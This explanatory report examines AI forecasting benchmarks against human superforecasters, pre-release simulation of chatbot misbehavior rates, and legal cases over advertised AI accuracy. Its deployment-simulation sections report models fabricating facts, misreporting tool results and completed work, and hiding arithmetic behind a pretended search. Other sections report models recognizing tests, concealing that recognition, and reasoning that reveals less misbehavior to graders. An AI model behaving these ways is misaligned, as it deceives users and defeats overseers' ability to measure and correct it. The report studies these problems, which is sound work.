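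Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a human record from a single exercise two years earlier. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The human record is also small. According to Dominus, half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on 57 resolved market questions.

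Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" is weaker, because Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine days. However, an average of eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment typically assigns 16 or more, according to its earlier criticism, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. That post also points out that AI developers can now study the question templates, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

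The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026. It doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten leading bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions.

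The *head-to-head score* on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
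|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The interval in the last row is based on that standard error.

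The bots' improvement is well supported. Their score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the difference. The evidence that they now match the professionals is much weaker. The summer result is compatible with a lead of more than six points for the professionals, about a third of their lead in the second quarter of 2025, and also with a six-point lead for the bots. The p-value of 0.935 means only that the result would be unsurprising if the teams were equal, and it would also be unsurprising if one team were two points better.

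To support a claim of equality, testers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole interval fits within that limit. With a limit of five points either way, the spring result would just qualify. The summer result would not, because its interval is wider, even though its score is closer to zero. A stricter limit would require far more questions. The spring scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,650 independent questions rather than 99.

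The individual rankings favor the people more than the team comparison does. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Individual rankings also depend more on luck, because the more people and bots Metaculus ranks, the more likely some are to be ranked too high or too low.

The same caution applies to the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about 50 questions. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring contest, and partway through the summer contest bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results and declines to conclude from them that bots equal human forecasters.

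### Are the systems copying the market?

ForecastBench's market questions come with the market's price from about ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They concluded that the tactic works but is little evidence of a model's own ability.

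Good Judgment complained that the institute did not return to the subject in its July announcement, leaving open whether the leading systems forecast independently. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

The institute subtracts the market's Brier score because it holds that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. It has also published a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive prices, but Dominus reports that the institute plans to retire that leaderboard.

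Dominus used the benchmark's data to calculate the score that pure copying would earn. The results use the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% earns 50, and a perfect forecaster earns 100. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
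|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without prices | 51.5 |
| The same models, with prices | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price helped the institute's test models a great deal, but they would have scored better by simply copying it. Cassi's system also uses the price, and it scored almost six points more than copying the price would have. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how an earlier version of the system made its own forecast, compared it with the market's and had a language model reconsider any large disagreement. That step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

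It is less certain that Cassi's system can keep beating the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because others had already singled out both forecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute singled out that system because it ranked so high on market questions, and Dominus' data probably include many of the same outcomes.

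Another way to test whether a system adds information to the market price is to combine its forecasts with that price. If the system only repeated the price, the combination would be no better than the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, found that its system did worse than the market consensus on heavily traded markets, but that combining the two did better than the consensus alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price did not reflect.

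The dispute matters for the question about the Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on the Fed's decisions since November 2024 and found that it matched the market but did not beat it. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a cut a 100% probability when the market's was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but the superforecasters gained very little. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, they scored 0, and a market at 92% would have scored 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, they would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85.

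*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), also published by the company, compares forecasts for 16 races in the US midterms. The company's forecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101. The forecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Since a national swing affects every race, their better score may reflect one good judgment about the election instead of several separate ones.

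A model that finds and repeats a good market price is useful to someone who wants the probability of a rate cut. But most questions have no market, so if a small business asks whether its main supplier will go bankrupt by June, the model has no price to repeat. The institute's test models scored barely above 50 on market questions without prices, though they also lacked search tools, so the leading systems would probably do better.

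### Conditional and causal questions

People often want to know what will happen if something else does, and models have been weak at predicting this. In the 2024 study, Karger and colleagues asked language models for the chances of pairs of events, such as a record stock market and a recession. The best model scored 0.130. The superforecasters hadn't forecast these pairs, but multiplying their forecasts for the separate events, as if the events were unrelated, gave a better score of 0.076.

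The blogger Scott Alexander spoke to people at the institute and reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a later test also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Causal questions are harder to grade. Suppose a model forecasts that unemployment will be higher in December 2027 if the Fed cuts its rate in March. The forecast could be right because the Fed tends to cut when the economy is weakening, even if the cut itself saves jobs. To measure the effect of the cut, testers would need to see the same year with and without it.

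In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities and fight wars. The models forecast what would happen up to 210 turns later, and the researchers continued the game to get the answers. They could also load the saved game, change one civilization's government to a republic and continue playing.

All nine models made better forecasts on average when told about the change. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 on the questions about the new republic, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It scored 0.169 on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and skill at the game may not carry over to economies. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions was only 0.43.

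### Distant and rare events

ForecastBench asks each dataset question with up to eight end dates, which fall 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The first human and AI forecasts date from July 2024, so the earliest three-year forecasts will come due in July 2027 and the earliest ten-year forecasts in 2034. For dataset questions, the finding of parity therefore rests only on forecasts up to a year ahead.

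In the Freeciv test, the average Brier score of the nine main models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210. The models also underestimated extreme outcomes. When they forecast how much gold a civilization would have, they gave a low figure that the actual amount should have fallen below only 10% of the time. In one analysis of the most distant forecasts, it fell below that figure about half the time. Researchers can replay a game until they have many rare disasters to test forecasts against, but real disasters happen too seldom to provide many cases.

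Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two commercial AI systems how likely the rate of US respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for 14 years whether all three are right or made the same mistake from the same evidence.

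Many of the market questions are also easy. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of them. A system can build a good record on these questions without showing much about how it handles surprises.

### A 5% forecast that came true

Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

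One such miss is some evidence that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but it can't show that they were, because one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the forecasters are well calibrated about AI, and a 10% chance that they are so cautious that the events they put at 5% happen half the time. The proof was ten times as likely if they are too cautious as if they are well calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are too cautious rises from 10% to about 53%. It would rise only to about 18% if being too cautious meant that these events happen 10% of the time.

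A run of misses would be stronger evidence. If five unrelated events each had a 5% chance, three or more would happen only about once in 900 cases. But forecasts about AI are closely related, since one unexpected advance can make many of them wrong at once. Lists of failed forecasts also leave out the ones that proved right. A fair test would collect every forecast of about 5% on AI progress before the outcomes were known, then count how many of the events happened.

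A model that matches superforecasters can still make this kind of error. If the superforecasters underestimate AI progress, a model that gives the same forecasts will underestimate it too.

### Results that arrive after release

Before release, a developer can grade a new model only on questions that resolve between the model's completion and its release. If a developer finishes a model on December 5, 2026 and plans to release it eight weeks later, only two of ForecastBench's eight end dates, the 7-day and 30-day ones, can arrive in time. The Fed's March decision comes more than 14 weeks after December 5, which is after the release.

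Early results are also unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below, according to Good Judgment. With 225 independent questions and the standard deviation of 0.15 used in earlier examples, a test can reliably detect only differences in Brier score of at least about 0.028, which is more than the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. Dominus cites the institute's finding that even after the 50-day wait, about 30% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions later drop out of it.

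By the time a longer record exists, the model it covers may no longer be the current one. xAI entered an early preview of Grok 4.20 in October 2025. The institute reported the preview's result in January 2026, when xAI already expected the full release to do better.

Most of the best results also belong to systems companies have built around one or more models, with their own searches, repeated forecasts and final adjustments. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good system of this kind gives a lead equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, while Alexander puts it at about six months. In spring 2026, none of the bots Metaculus made by giving a model a standard prompt and a news search reached the top ten among bots. Metaculus reports that one of them, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 33rd in that season's Metaculus Cup. That was in the top 3% of more than 1,100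 people, but only 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

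## How closely do measurements before release match behaviour after it?

A developer can forecast how often its new model will invent facts in use and check the forecast within weeks of release, whereas forecasts about elections or interest rates can take months or years to grade. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models by running earlier users' conversations through each new model before it replaced the old one.

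Most safety tests can't forecast how a model will behave after release, because their prompts are unlike what people usually type. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts would score 1, similarity within the test sets was 0.18 in wording and 0.19 in meaning. Similarity between the tests and the real messages was only about 0.06 on both measures. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because ordinary messages cover far more subjects than a list of harmful requests. Real attacks on chatbots may also be much closer to the tests than ordinary messages are.

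As Kaur points out, the 3/*n* limit from a test without failures therefore applies to ordinary use only under some assumption that links the test prompts to users' prompts.

### Replaying old conversations

*Deployment simulation* has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
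3. Have another language model grade each reply for particular kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and any conversation with an attached file.

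Four of the 20 categories bear on truthfulness. The table gives the number of flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts (presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't) | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty (presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete) | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
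| False statements about tools (misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result) | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| False statements about completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would roughly triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate. But for the other three categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast. The simulation predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall, but it rose to 2.5 times the predicted rate.

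### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested new models on *challenging prompts*, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with simulation on nine types of forbidden content, such as hate and extremism. In 13 cases, the rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

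In three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong, all three about extremism, no model had failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change enough to count in this comparison. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

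None of these cases involved truthfulness, because the challenging prompts covered only forbidden content. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecasts of actual misbehavior rates. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, correlations calculated from the published rates are about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

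Williams and colleagues tested whether simulation beats the assumption of no change. They *preregistered* the test, meaning they filed their forecasts and method of analysis before looking at the outcomes. On a form of the logarithmic score, simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

That result came largely from a few categories. The simulation's losses on fabricated facts almost exactly canceled its gains on false statements about tools. Most of the remaining deficit came from "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

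Simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The team filed its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method. Later it corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. In the comparison with challenging prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

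Simulation can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is only one case, found in hindsight, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

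### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test setup differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release.

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 real replies. When it replays its own users' conversations, the rate falls to 20 because the setup is unrealistic. When it replays GPT-5.2's older conversations instead, the rate rises to 25. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of 1.6.

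In the real data, the setup caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on the outside world. If someone asked about that morning's news, a model replaying the conversation weeks later may get different search results.

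The 2.5-fold figure is encouraging, but it covers a gap of only weeks. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from March 12 to 26. The figure gives little idea of how much conversations change over a year, or when an election prompts many questions that users weren't asking a month earlier.

Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In a typical category, they varied more within one release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the model during that time. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Similarly, the latest score on a dated benchmark usually predicts the next score better than an average of old scores does.

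Later releases have added less evidence than they could have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in July, forecast about 10% less concealed uncertainty than in GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false statements about completed work. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It had GPT-5.5 replay conversations from that model's own users, and the median error for misaligned behaviour, the group that includes the four truthfulness categories, was 1.5-fold. This tests how realistic the setup is, but doesn't include any error from changes in what people ask.

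### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the original study at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with private data.

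Williams and colleagues had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The conversations were two to three years old but still worked fairly well for ordinary chat. They report that for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

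The forecasts were far worse for six kinds of misbehavior that arise mostly when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. These six include all four truthfulness categories. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors in this group at about 37 times those in the other categories. That ratio is hard to interpret because it must use a different measure from the 3.6-fold average error they give for all eight kinds of misaligned behavior. Six errors that large would push the average far higher. In a separate statistical comparison, these six were also significantly harder to predict. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, so little of it resembled a long task.

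Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts, so without the reasoning a grader has little evidence of whether the model concealed any.

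### Can models recognize a test?

If a model is more careful in tests than in use, its scores will overstate how well it behaves after release. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, usually because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It classified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. According to OpenAI, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

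This shows that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it noticed while answering. Testers therefore often search a model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but they will miss any recognition the model doesn't write down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

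Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, while keeping that recognition out of its reasoning. They then tried several methods of reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that awareness had little effect on how open models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

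Most of this work is about safety, not factual accuracy. Recognizing a test can't help a model give a minister's name that it never learned, but it might make the model more willing to admit doubt. Awareness of being tested is therefore probably a bigger problem for measurements of honesty and abstention than for measurements of knowledge.

Models don't always treat simulated use like real use, especially when it involves tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, with another language model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although several different models had produced that traffic.

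Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior on these tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehavior. The graders rely on that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehavior they could no longer see.

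Apollo Research tested Astra separately and found that the model remarked on being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

### Answers that become false later

In deployment simulation, a grader can spot an invented court ruling or a hidden doubt if the model's reasoning shows it. But the grader can't know which of today's correct answers will become false because of later events.

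The rate of fabricated facts after release could match the forecast even while the model became less truthful, because the grader compares a reply with the model's own reasoning. If Indonesia gets another finance minister in February, for example, a model without newer information may go on naming Suahasil in both its reasoning and its reply, and the grader wouldn't flag the outdated name.

OpenAI tests factual accuracy more directly with conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce errors, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

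A developer could instead fact-check a model's replies to a random sample of replayed conversations. That would estimate how often its answers are false at the time of the test. To find out how many become false later, the developer would have to save the replies and check them again after several months.

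## Which claims can a developer support before release, and for how long?

A developer has to describe a new model's accuracy on release day, months before anyone can recheck the model's replies. Whether it can honestly make a claim depends on how much that claim assumes about the future. The five claims in this table are ordered from least to most ambitious, and their figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption | What ends it | What would refute it |
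|---|---|---|---|---|
| This output is correct. | A check of the output itself, such as a formal proof or an official record | The checker works, and the checked statement means what readers think it means | For a proved theorem, nothing; for a current fact, the next change | An error in the proof, the statement or the record |
| The model scores 90% on questions about finance ministers, as of December 1. | A random sample of such questions, an answer key for that date and a margin of error | The sample is representative and the model hasn't trained on it | A new version of the model or its tools, or any change in the facts | A second sample from the same date gives a clearly different score |
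| It will score 87% to 91% next quarter if drift stays gradual. | Several dated scores, including a recent one | No sudden break in the facts, the questions or the tools | The end of the quarter, or a break that the developer described in advance | A score outside the range with no such break |
| It forecasts as well as the market price on economic questions up to 90 days ahead. | Forecasts and prices for the same resolved questions, and a limit, set beforehand, on how large a gap would matter | Future questions and surprises resemble the tested ones | A new version, a change in the market or a review date | New questions show a gap larger than the limit |
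| It will be truthful whatever happens. | No test before release can supply it | None, because the claim allows no exceptions | Nothing | One false answer |

A user who gets a machine-checked proof of a lemma needs only the first claim. A developer can't check every reply that names a minister, so a user who asks for a minister's name has to rely on the second or third claim. A user who asks how likely an interest rate cut is in the spring needs the fourth.

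The wording of an answer can also affect how long it stays true. A reply that names Suahasil as Indonesia's finance minister becomes false when someone else takes the post, but adding "as of December 5, 2026" prevents this.

If the developer defines a break in the third claim's condition as "a large drop in the score", no score can refute the claim. The developer should instead specify beforehand which outside events count as breaks, such as a general election or a change of search provider.

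### Why testing can't support the fifth claim

After a model's release, Indonesia might keep its finance minister through March 2027, or the president might appoint someone new in February. If these two futures are identical until release, every test before release gives the same result in both. A model without web search also gives the same name in March in both, so it is wrong in at least one, and the developer cannot tell from test scores which future is coming.

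Giving probabilities instead of names doesn't solve the problem. Whatever probability a model gives a rate cut, its Brier score will be 0.25 or worse for at least one of the two outcomes. So for any set of forecasts about unconnected events, some combination of outcomes would give the model a score no better than if it had said 50% every time. A claim that holds "whatever happens" has to cover that combination, even if it is very improbable.

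Web search helps with the question about the minister, because the model can find the February appointment. But the search could also return last year's page, which adds a third possible future. A model is safe in every possible future only if it asserts nothing that later events can make false. Such a model could prove theorems and state facts with their dates, but it would have to decline everything else, including questions about future events.

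Nobody advertises the fifth claim in those words, but "highly accurate" comes close when it has no population or date attached, because readers can apply it to any question on any day. Stanford HAI gives the example of Anthropic crediting Claude with "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", a ​claim that is hard to refute with any test result.

### Working out an expiry date

For simple facts, a developer can estimate how long a score will last. Suppose a model without search is right about a share *a* of some set of facts on the day of the test, and the facts change at random, lasting *L* years on average. After *t* years a share *e*^(−*t*/*L*) of them will be unchanged, so the model's accuracy will be about *a* × *e*^(−*t*/*L*). It falls to a chosen minimum *b* after

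*t* = *L* × ln(*a*/*b*)

If ministers stay in office for two years on average, a model that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 85% in about 42 days. But a model that scores 90% on a 1,000-question test could have a true accuracy of 88.1%, the lower end of the 95% interval, and would then reach 85% in 26 days. For facts that last 20 years on average, a model starting at 88.1% would take nearly nine months to reach 85%.

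A fixed schedule of re-tests will therefore suit some subjects badly. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. In three months, the model in the example would fall from 90% to about 79% on ministers, but would lose only about one point on the facts that change more slowly.

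Re-testing can be cheap. If the developer expects a score of 90%, about 315 new questions give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. Jiang and colleagues spent about six cents per question finding current answers, so 315 questions would cost about $20, plus the cost of having people check the answers, since about one in ten that Jiang and colleagues found was wrong. A developer that ran this test monthly at the usual 95% level would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm of a drop in a year, so it makes sense to follow an alarm with a larger test before changing the product.

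### Two advertised accuracy rates

US authorities have already judged claims of this kind. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. According to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of the settlement (2024), Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same rate.

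If *n* trials produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. To support such a low rate, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error. It had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then, but reviewing 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

The rate also needs a unit, but the attorney general quotes it without one. If the unit is a statement and each summary contains 50 statements, one error per 100,000 statements means one error per 2,000 summaries.

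The attorney general found the metrics "likely inaccurate" but announced no measured error rate to compare with the advertised one. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denied wrongdoing and stood by its advertised rate. It also stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement, Healthcare Dive reports. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether that rate was accurate.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarizes the remedy, which covers how Pieces describes its accuracy. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about misuses that make errors more likely. A hospital could use this information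 to judge whether the advertised rate is likely to hold for its own patients. It would also need the test date, because the software and the patients may have changed since.

Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, challenged that claim in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). According to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers were submitting marketing copy. The FTC cited testing in which the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Even if the 98% figure was right for academic writing, it did not apply to the text customers were submitting.

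An FTC official said that Workado's AI-text detector "did no better than a coin toss." The FTC's press release gives the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, which would justify the comparison if that content included both AI-written and human-written texts. If the 53% is instead the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, the comparison may be unfair, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written texts. A detector that caught 53% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 5% of human-written ones would be right 74% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

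The FTC approved its final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC explains that Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The proposed order, which was to last 20 years with some exceptions, required evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It also gave Workado one day after making a claim to post a description of its evidence online.

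The word "timeliness" matters most for a changing domain. A detector that recognized AI writing from 2023 may miss text from 2026 models, so even a large and careful test from 2023 could be poor evidence for an advertisement today. But the FTC did not accuse Workado of relying on an old test, so the case doesn't settle how old a test can be.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of *high-risk* systems to declare an accuracy level with their product. These systems include AI for certain uses in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it for facts.

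The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Its instructions must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used. *Article 13* requires the instructions to also state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider therefore has to publish both a test result and a conditional prediction of the system's accuracy in use.

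No provider has to comply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

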